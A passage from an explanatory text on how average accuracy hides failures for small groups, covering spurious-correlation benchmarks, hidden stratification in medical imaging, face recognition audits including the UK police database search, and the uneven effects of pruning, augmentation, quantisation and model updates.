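Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the earlier layers and train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on CelebA, close to the results of group DRO. The method needs group labels only for the small set. However, average accuracy fell by about four points on both tasks, so this remedy also lowers accuracy for some groups.

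Retraining the last layer can only work if the earlier layers contain the right features. In one test, each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a car or truck at the bottom, and the digit always matched the label in training. The new last layer could not distinguish cars from trucks well, because the network had been able to ignore the vehicle, which was harder to classify than the digit. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but that the model remains susceptible to misleading features.

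### Is Waterbirds too simple?

A method's success on Waterbirds does not reliably predict its success elsewhere. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that last-layer retraining had the best published result on Waterbirds and the second-worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. They do not conclude that Waterbirds is a bad test, since ordinary training fails on some of its groups, different methods get different scores, and methods rank similarly on benchmarks of similar difficulty. NICO++ seems to be hard for reasons that have little to do with misleading features, so correcting for those features helps little there. Bell and colleagues do object to CelebA as a benchmark, because it links hair colour to a binary gender label that an outside annotator assigned.

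Gains also vary greatly in later comparisons. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports that last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 16 to 34 points on three of eight datasets and changed it by at most 3 points on the other five. The largest gain was from 41.7 to 75.8 per cent. On that dataset, a stronger network with ordinary training reached 75.6 per cent, so almost all of the improvement was possible without last-layer retraining.

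Tan and colleagues include Waterbirds in their 2026 benchmark of fairness methods but warn that the dataset may be "over-simplistic" as a test of fairness. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but not on datasets with demographic groups. Last-layer retraining, for example, raised accuracy in the worse-served group from 84.2 to 89.1 per cent on Waterbirds, but left it at 83.8 per cent on CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair and the groups were women and men. A pasted-in background may be easier to correct for than the many differences between groups of people.

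Their Waterbirds figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because they group images by background alone. About 22 per cent of the test images with a land background show waterbirds. If a model classifies 60 per cent of these and 99 per cent of the landbirds correctly, its accuracy on land backgrounds is 90 per cent, which largely hides the 40 per cent error rate on the waterbirds.

High scores call for caution for other reasons too. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) points to "potential benchmark overfitting", since several methods score higher than a reference model on the standard version of the task. A high score can also depend on help that a developer would not normally have. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trains models on edited images, for example with the background replaced. On Waterbirds, this approach beat methods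 that use group labels when it could select from the benchmarks' own ready-made edits, but it did worse when it had to generate the edits itself.

However, the task is not yet trivial for general-purpose models. *SpurLens* (2025) describes the dataset as synthetic and simplified, but still found substantial gaps between matching and misleading backgrounds in every multimodal model it tested. Tan and colleagues tested models without any training on the task. Qwen2.5-VL had an accuracy of 91.3 per cent on its worse background, while LLaVA-1.6 had 81.3 per cent and a gap of 11.4 points.

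New members of a group may also differ from those seen in training, since 56 images cannot represent every waterbird on land. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, extend group DRO to address this. Their method trains the model to handle shifts in each group's features up to a distance proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the group's size, so it allows for larger shifts in smaller groups. When they changed the make-up of a minority group between training and testing, existing methods performed poorly, while theirs still performed well.

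### Groups that nobody listed

All these methods need someone to know, at some stage, which groups matter. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a class contains important subgroups that nobody has labelled. One of their models was built to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random case with the condition higher than a random case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

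The model's AUC was 0.87 overall. A radiologist who looked through its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. In the test data, 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases had one. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening, than on those already being treated.

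A second model detected 98.1 per cent of hip fractures, but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 38 of the 643 cases. Even if the model had missed every subtle fracture, it would have detected about 93 per cent of fractures overall.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subgroups, each with a weakness:

- Experts can list and label subgroups in advance, but they may leave out an important one.
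- Someone can examine the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern.
- A program can sort cases into clusters with similar features and compare their error rates. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17 per cent of the high-error cluster and 84 per cent of the low-error one. On X-rays of limbs, clustering did not separate the relevant subgroups.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes another problem with clustering. Training encourages a network to ignore variations irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how a scanner produced the image. If those variations cause the errors, the network's features may lack the information needed to find the errors. Hospital records may not help either, since *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always follow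 recorded attributes.

An approximate list of groups can still be useful. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. With the resulting 64 groups, group DRO reached 78.9 per cent accuracy in the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7 per cent when it had the correct groups and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training. But lipstick is closely related to sex, and a developer who knows nothing about the hidden group has no reason to choose a good substitute. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses only 287 hand-marked images to train a program to separate birds from their surroundings, but the method is designed on the assumption that the background is the problem.

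Alavi notes that without such knowledge it is impossible in general to identify the misleading feature, because two different accounts of how the data arose can fit the data equally well. If every waterbird in the training data were on water and every landbird on land, nothing in the data would show whether the labels referred to the birds or the backgrounds. Likewise, the guarantees for class losses do not cover any group that nobody listed.

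Correcting for a known feature can even harm an unlisted group. Alavi proves this for a simple model in which the features' influences add up. Suppose the bird's appearance contributes 2 points towards the right answer. The background adds 3 points if it matches the bird and subtracts 3 if it doesn't, and a watermark on the photograph adds or subtracts 2 in the same way. An image with a misleading background and a matching watermark scores 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so the model gets it right. If a developer stops the model from using the watermark, the score drops to 2 − 3 = −1, and the model gets it wrong. Images in which both features mislead go from −3 to −1, so the model still gets them wrong.

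A developer who had recorded only the watermarks would see the gap between images with matching and misleading watermarks close completely. It would close because the model did worse on images with matching watermarks and no better on those with misleading ones.

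## Face recognition tested by demographic group

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds so that high average accuracy could hide a model's failures on small groups. In 2017, two researchers found the same pattern in commercial face analysis products. Testers have since measured face recognition systems by group too, including one that British police search about 25,000 times a month. These systems make two kinds of error, and the simplest way to reduce one for every group increases the other.

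### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each system labelled a photograph of a face "female" or "male". Existing collections of test photographs contained few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government collection, 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4 per cent were lighter-skinned men.

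The researchers therefore assembled a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". The table gives the share of each group that the systems mislabelled.

| System | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
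|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Tossing a coin would mislabel half of each group, so two of the systems did only moderately better than that on darker-skinned women.

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test set. With the mix of people in IJB-A, IBM's four group rates would average

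0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 = 5.1 per cent.

This is less than half the rate on the balanced set, although the system would still mislabel more than a third of darker-skinned women. Splitting the results by skin type alone would also have hidden much of the problem. Face++ mislabelled 16.5 per cent of darker-skinned people, and almost all of them were women.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so image quality could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African members, who included people with lighter and darker skin and whose portraits were of consistent quality. On these portraits, Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and made no errors on the other groups.

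The audit is strong evidence of a gap, but it can't establish that class or group imbalance caused it. The companies did not say what data they had trained on, and skin colour may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in that data.

### The follow-up audit

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies' systems on the same portraits and added two other companies. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had all updated their systems within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company, and their overall error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

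Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the test set, so their improvement alone lowered the overall error rate by between 3.8 and 6.5 points. On a balanced test set, reducing errors for the worst group was also an effective way to improve the average. But these figures do not show that all four groups improved, because a group that started with almost no errors could have got slightly worse without much effect on the overall rate.

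Even after the largest fall, the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 4 per cent. The systems from the two added companies, Amazon and Kairos, did much worse. Amazon's mislabelled 8.66 per cent of people overall and 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's mislabelled 6.60 and 22.50 per cent.

This contrast suggests that public criticism pushed the three named companies to improve. The evidence is fairly weak, since there were only five companies and the named ones were not chosen at random. The named companies also knew which portraits the auditors would probably use again, so they may have improved less on other photographs.

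### How NIST measures face matching

Recognising whose face is in a photograph is a different task from labelling the face "female" or "male". A face recognition system calculates a similarity score for two photographs and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A false match occurs when the system matches photographs of two different people, and a missed match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

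The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures both kinds of error in algorithms that developers submit. For false matches, it compares high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth, using 50 groups made from two sexes, five age groups and five regions. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or pictures of very tall people taken with the camera at the wrong height. False match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, because an algorithm can give systematically higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. Too few examples of a group in the training data can cause this.

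In 2019, NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. Algorithms have improved a great deal overall, but *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reports that the differences between groups remained in NIST's latest results even as the leading algorithms changed.

The size of the remaining differences depends on whether they are measured as ratios or in percentage points. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, an earlier summary of NIST's tests, notes that the worst-served group's false match rate was often more than 100 times the best-served group's. Yet the absolute differences were often below one percentage point, and many algorithms correctly matched 98 to 99 per cent of genuine pairs in every group.

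Better algorithms need not have smaller gaps in false matches between groups, because NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall. At that threshold, an algorithm that separates faces better can miss fewer genuine matches, but it has the same overall false match rate as the others. Only how the false matches are divided among the groups can change, and developers don't improve the average by dividing them more evenly.

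A small difference per comparison can also become a large one when a system searches a database. Suppose the false match rate, f, is 2 in a million for one group and 200 in a million for another, and that the search compares a picture with 10,000 photographs of other people from the same group. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^10,000.

This is 2 per cent for the first group and 86 per cent for the second, although the underlying rates differ by only 0.02 percentage points. NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so testers have to measure searches directly.

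### The UK police search

The UK's Police National Database contains about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police search it with pictures of unknown people from sources such as security cameras and phones. A trained operator and then an investigator look at the candidates the software returns. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police treat these results as intelligence rather than evidence.

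The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a direct test of the search software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. They searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

In 3,513 searches, the database contained a photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any candidate was a mistake. The table gives the share of these searches that returned at least one candidate (false positives). It also gives the share of searches for people in the database that did not return the right photograph among the two best candidates (missed matches).

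| Group | False positives, threshold 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Missed matches, threshold 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
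| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

Raising the threshold can remove candidates from a list but never add any. Whatever the algorithm and training data, it therefore cannot increase any group's false positives or reduce any group's missed matches. This guarantees that no group does worse on false positives, even though the software has not improved.

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, for example, removes every remaining false positive in the test but increases missed matches in all six groups. Whether the change harms any group therefore depends on which error is counted. If both matter, neither raising the threshold nor lowering it back is a Pareto improvement.

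Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increases missed matches by 15.9 points for Black men and by 0.6 points for Asian men. It closes the gap in false positives completely but opens a gap of 16 points in missed matches. The worst-off group also changes from Black women, who have by far the most false positives at 0.80, to Black men, who have few false positives at 0.80 but the most missed matches at 0.90.

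A separate threshold for each group could balance the errors better. At 0.85, Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent and a missed match rate of 2.0 per cent, much closer to the results for white women at 0.80. But an operator would first have to decide the sex and ethnicity of an unknown person, and would apply the wrong threshold if they guessed wrong.

Which error matters more depends on the use. A missed match at a passport gate delays the traveller. In a police search, a missed match may leave a crime unsolved, while a false positive puts an uninvolved person from the custody database on a list of possible suspects. A lower threshold mostly benefits different people from those it puts at risk, and both can belong to the same demographic group.

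### What the police did with the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council acknowledged in documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 potential matches to 3,500.

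These figures do not show how many useful leads the forces lost, because a potential match can be the wrong person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. However, the volunteers' photographs were generally good. Genuine matches probably score lower with security camera images, so the same threshold would miss more of them. To judge the trade-off, the police would have needed to know how many of the lost potential matches were correct.

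The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using in December 2025. The Home Office did say that, at the police setting, the software returns the true match in over 99 per cent of searches when the person is in the database. In the laboratory's tests, the overall rate was that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match.

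The Home Office's published response relied on human checks and a new algorithm. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought an algorithm that it said could run at settings with no significant demographic variation. Better software can reduce both kinds of error for every group, which changing the threshold cannot do. Upgrading the old product might also have helped. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that version 5.9 was already available and quotes the maker as saying its upgrades had significantly reduced bias.

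Human checks have proved less reliable than the official account suggested. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story, police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a search result was not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

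Testing each demographic group separately also did little to help outside oversight while the results stayed private. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for police use of such technology.

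### When fairness measures disagree

Even if everyone counts only false positives, the gap between two groups can shrink by one measure and grow by another, as the laboratory's results for Black and white women show.

| Threshold | Black women | White women | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 | 99 |

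As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference between the two groups' error rates falls by more than four-fifths, while their ratio becomes about 20 times as large. Both groups have a lower rate of this error at 0.80. The ratio of 99 is very imprecise, because its denominator is a rate of 0.1 per cent with an equally large standard error.

Shares of the candidate list can mislead in the same way, because a threshold can lower everyone's risk of being wrongly returned while raising one group's share. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top candidate in searches for people not in the database, assuming that the demographics of the people in the search pictures matched arrest figures. About 1 per cent of the people in those pictures would be Black women. Black women would make up 4 per cent of the top candidates with no threshold and 9 per cent with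 a threshold of 0.70. However, every search returns a candidate without the threshold, and only 13 per cent do with it. A Black woman would therefore be the top candidate in 4 per cent of all these searches without the threshold and in about 1.2 per cent with it. For white men, the figure would fall from 47 to about 3.8 per cent, which is a larger proportional drop.

If all six groups appeared equally often in the search pictures, Black women would make up 37 per cent of the top candidates at the same threshold. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the pictures can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias.

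With more than two groups, a gap can be summarised in more ways. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners into why no single fairness measure can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. NIST publishes several measures for each algorithm, including the worst group's rate divided by the best group's, the worst group's rate divided by the mean, and the average distance of the groups' rates from their geometric mean on a logarithmic scale.

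These can rank two algorithms in opposite orders. Suppose algorithms A and B have the following numbers of false matches per 100,000 comparisons in four groups.

| Algorithm | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ mean | Logarithmic spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 1.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 3.0 | 0.36 |

Lower is better on all three measures. B looks fairer on the first and third because A serves one group exceptionally well, while A looks fairer on the second because B serves one group much worse than the rest. The two algorithms have almost the same average, so overall accuracy gives little reason to choose one over the other. Replacing B with A would help groups 1 and 4 but harm groups 2 and 3, so a buyer who insisted that no group be served worse than before would have to keep whichever algorithm was already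 in use.

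## Pruned, augmented and updated image models

Developers often change a working model to make it smaller, more accurate or more up to date. They usually check that its average accuracy has held up, but the average can hide large losses in a few classes. In a test with 1,000 classes of equal size, ten classes could each lose 20 points while the average fell by only 0.2 points.

### Pruned networks

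Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, so that it needs less memory and computation. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) tested whether pruning reduces accuracy equally across classes. They used ResNet-50 networks and ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. Networks trained in the same way still differ by chance, so they trained 30 at each level of pruning and 30 without pruning.

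For each class, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They then used Welch's t-test to check whether the average result differed between pruned and unpruned networks by more than chance would explain. They counted a class as changed if chance alone would produce a difference that large at most 5 per cent of the time. They did the same for quantisation, which stores a network's numbers less precisely.

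| Change to the network | Average accuracy | Classes changed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit numbers, two methods | 76.1% and 76.5% | 144 and 119 |

Even if compression had affected them all equally, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would have passed this test by chance. The results for 30 per cent pruning and 16-bit numbers are therefore weak evidence of uneven effects, but chance cannot explain the results for heavier pruning.

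The counts also include classes that gained relative to the average. Removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered overall accuracy by four points, so a class that lost one point counts as a relative gain. But the average loss was far larger than the average gain, so the damage was concentrated in a few classes.

Some of this damage may come from the labels. Hooker and colleagues identified the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90 per cent pruning, these made up about 10 per cent of the test images. In a human study, 85 participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of these images, compared with 9 per cent of the others. They also found several objects in 59 per cent of these images, compared with 40 per cent of the others.

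### Pruning and demographic groups

The later study *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) looked at demographic groups in CelebA, where the task was again to recognise blond hair. Removing 95 per cent of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 per cent. The table shows how often the networks wrongly labelled a person blond (false positives) and how often they missed a blond person. The figures after pruning are calculated from the relative changes that the researchers report.

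| Group | False positives, before | After | Missed blond people, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Women | 4.12% | 4.38% | 19.1% | 26.8% |

The researchers conclude that pruning amplifies bias against under-represented groups. False positives rose by 49.5 per cent for men but only 6.3 per cent for women, a difference they link to how few blond men appear in the training photographs.

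However, men still had far fewer false positives than women after pruning, and the gap between the two groups narrowed slightly on both kinds of error. The share of blond people who were missed rose more among women, in both percentage points and relative terms. There is therefore clearer evidence that pruning harmed both groups than that it widened the gap between them. The gap between age groups did widen, as the error rate rose from 5.2 to 6.2 per cent for people labelled young and from 5.7 to 7.8 per cent for everyone else.

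### Cropped training images

Data augmentation gives a network altered copies of its training images so that it learns to ignore irrelevant differences. One common method, random cropping, cuts out a piece of each image and enlarges it. With standard settings, the piece can be as small as 8 per cent of the original.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different minimum crop sizes and averaged the results over 20 networks for each size. Smaller crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68 to 46 per cent on the class "barn spider" and from 62 to 40 per cent on "academic gown". In a formal test, 4.5 per cent of classes had not benefited from cropping. The share varied with the type of network, and was only 1.0 per cent for one newer type and 0.1 per cent for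 another.

Their explanation is that some objects are still recognisable in a small crop and others are not. For some classes, 8 per cent of the image is enough, while others start to become unrecognisable when about half the image is missing. Cropping can therefore make a balanced dataset imbalanced, because some classes end up with fewer usable examples.

To protect the classes that cropping harms, Balestriero and colleagues cropped only the images of classes that benefit. The other classes still lost accuracy as fast as when every class was cropped, even though the network never saw cropped versions of their images.

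### Ambiguous labels

Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) later re-examined these losses in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, using revised ImageNet labels in which people had marked every reasonable answer for each test image. When the network trained with the smallest crops, 83 classes were more than 4 points below their best accuracy under the original labels, but only 37 were under the revised labels, and none of those was more than 11 points below. For "barn spider", the smallest crops gave the best result.

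Overlapping labels explain many of the reported losses. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Cropping can make a network predict one name more often than the other, which lowers the accuracy of one class without making the answers worse. About 16 per cent of the confusions in the most affected classes were of this kind.

Another 21 per cent involved objects that often appear together, such as academic gowns and the caps worn with them. About 53 per cent were between similar objects, such as violins and cellos, and 10 per cent were between unrelated ones, such as bath towels and pillows. Most of these were real mistakes.

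According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the obvious remedy failed because a small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keeps the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. To help the class "wheel", a developer has to change how the training program crops cars. The researchers therefore used milder cropping for the 50 classes that the network had begun to predict wrongly most often. The table compares this with other approaches, using the original labels.

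| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 8% of the image | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Down to 60% of the image | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 confusing classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The targeted change recovered nearly half of the difference between the first two rows for the harmed classes and barely lowered the average. But the other 950 classes lost about 0.2 points on average, so at least one of them got worse. A developer who required every class to keep its accuracy would have to reject this change too.

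### Compressed language models

For language models, the groups at risk include speakers of languages other than English. Developers often quantise these models to run them on cheaper hardware, and many quantisation methods use a small sample of text, usually in English, to decide how to round the numbers.

In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024), compression lowered the scores of a 103-billion-parameter model by 0.7 per cent in languages that use the Latin alphabet and by 1.9 per cent in others. Automatic tests missed much of the damage, showing drops of 1.7 per cent in Japanese and 0.3 per cent in French where human evaluators reported 16.0 and 16.6 per cent. The human results suggest that French fared no better than Japanese.

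Compressing a model can lower its average score across languages without lowering its score on an English test. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compressed the model Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with a common method called GPTQ. The model's score on an English knowledge test stayed at 61.4 per cent, but its average on a similar test in 14 languages fell from 56.0 to 49.3 per cent. With another 4-bit method, the average fell only to 54.2 per cent. *UniComp* found no consistent extra loss for languages with little training data.

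Compression to 3 bits does much more harm. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the perplexity of a model with 3 billion parameters became 4.37 times as high in Arabic and 1.35 times as high in English. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so the average loss rose by about 1.47 in Arabic and 0.30 in English. English speakers would have noticed the change too, since accuracy on an English knowledge test fell from 64.7 to 41.8 per cent.

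Thomas then compared two ways of repairing the model: a single correction for all languages and a separate correction for each. On average across four languages, they undid almost the same share of the damage, 64.6 and 65.4 per cent. But the separate corrections undid more of the damage than the shared one for Arabic (78.8 per cent, up from 69.9) and less for French (38.2 per cent, down from 54.0).

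The choice of sample text can also help. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) tested 4-bit models on ten languages, including isiXhosa, Yoruba and Hausa. Samples in several languages usually gave lower perplexity than English samples. In one model, isiXhosa text also helped with the related languages Zulu and Sotho.

Not every study finds that compression harms other languages more than English. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (Borgersen and Goodwin, 2025) found no disproportionate loss in a model with 70 billion parameters, and no significant benefit from using samples in other languages. *Towards Inclusive NLP* (Alshehhi, Sharshar and Guizani, 2025) found that 4-bit and 8-bit models largely kept their accuracy in Arabic, English and Indic languages, whereas heavy pruning greatly reduced it. The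 risk seems highest when developers compress small models heavily, and these are also the models most likely to be meant for cheap devices.

### Right answers that turn wrong

A developer could release a new model only if it does at least as well as the old one on every class. This rule protects class averages, but individuals within a class can still get worse results.

Suppose the old model correctly labels 160 of a class's 200 examples. The new model corrects 30 of the 40 mistakes but mislabels 20 people whom the old model labelled correctly. Recall rises from 80 to 85 per cent, so the update passes despite these 20 new errors, which researchers call negative flips. The change in a class's recall is the share of examples that are newly correct minus the share that are newly wrong, so it doesn't show how large either share is.

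Negative flips are common even when nothing important has changed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks with the same design and ImageNet training data but different random starting points. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. If each network was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would turn 5.2 per cent of all answers from right to wrong. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with one of these two produced about 3 per cent negative flips.

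Yan and colleagues reduced the number of negative flips by penalising the new network when its outputs differed from the old one's, especially on examples that the old one got right. For a smaller network, this cut negative flips from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent of all test images, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3 to 30.5 per cent. Averaging the outputs of many networks for both the old and the new model cut negative flips to 1.7 per cent and also lowered the error rate, but required about 16 times as many parameters.

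A stricter rule would allow no negative flips. No class could then get worse, but almost any retrained model would break the rule. A developer could always comply by keeping the old model. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work by Xie and colleagues that first limited negative flips to zero or a small constant, then relaxed that limit into a training penalty, which discourages negative flips but still allows them.

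It is also hard to predict which correct answers will become wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), as its title indicates, finds no signal that works in every case for new versions of language models. It counts negative flips as a share of the answers that were right before, which gives 12.5 per cent in the example with 200 people. Yan and colleagues count them as a share of all answers, which gives 10 per cent.

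### Auditing fairness across updates

An outside auditor has to assess an update without controlling how the developer makes it. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) study audits that run the updated model and the original on the same labelled cases to find out whether the update widened or narrowed the gap between groups. They found that the reliability of the margin of error can depend on how the auditor calculates it, so a more conclusive result is not necessarily better evidence.

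Ceross and Zhu recommend that auditors state in advance how large a change must be to matter and report each group's results separately. The release rule requires separate results because the gap between groups can narrow while both do worse.

A thorough audit can take months, and the owner may want to change the model in the meantime. Ajarra and Basu (2026) address this in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* with a method that estimates a fairness measure and identifies which possible updates would leave it unchanged. They focus on statistical parity, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive answer. This difference can stay the same while accuracy falls, for example if a lender approves as many people in each group as before but chooses borrowers who are less likely to repay. An audit of statistical parity therefore cannot show whether an update follows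 the release rule.

### How much data the rule needs

A test set contains only a sample of the people or images in a class, so measured recall differs from true recall by chance. If recall is p and the test has n examples, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 90 per cent recall, the margin is about 8 points for 50 examples and 3 points for 400. In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026), the standard deviation of a model's measured accuracy in Kinyarwanda fell from 4.32 points with 50 test items to 0.51 points with 400. Tests of less common languages are often small. *Offline AI Modules* (2026), for example, evaluates compressed models on 80 news items per language, which would give a margin of about 7 points at 90 per cent recall.

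Because of this noise, a developer cannot simply reject every update in which some class's measured recall falls. Even if an update leaves every class's expected recall unchanged, each class has nearly an even chance of a lower score, so with 20 classes at least one will almost certainly score lower.

Counting only statistically significant falls helps, but not enough. If 20 unchanged groups each get a test at the 5 per cent level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

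1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

Testing each group at the 0.25 per cent level lowers this to about 5 per cent but makes real harm harder to detect.

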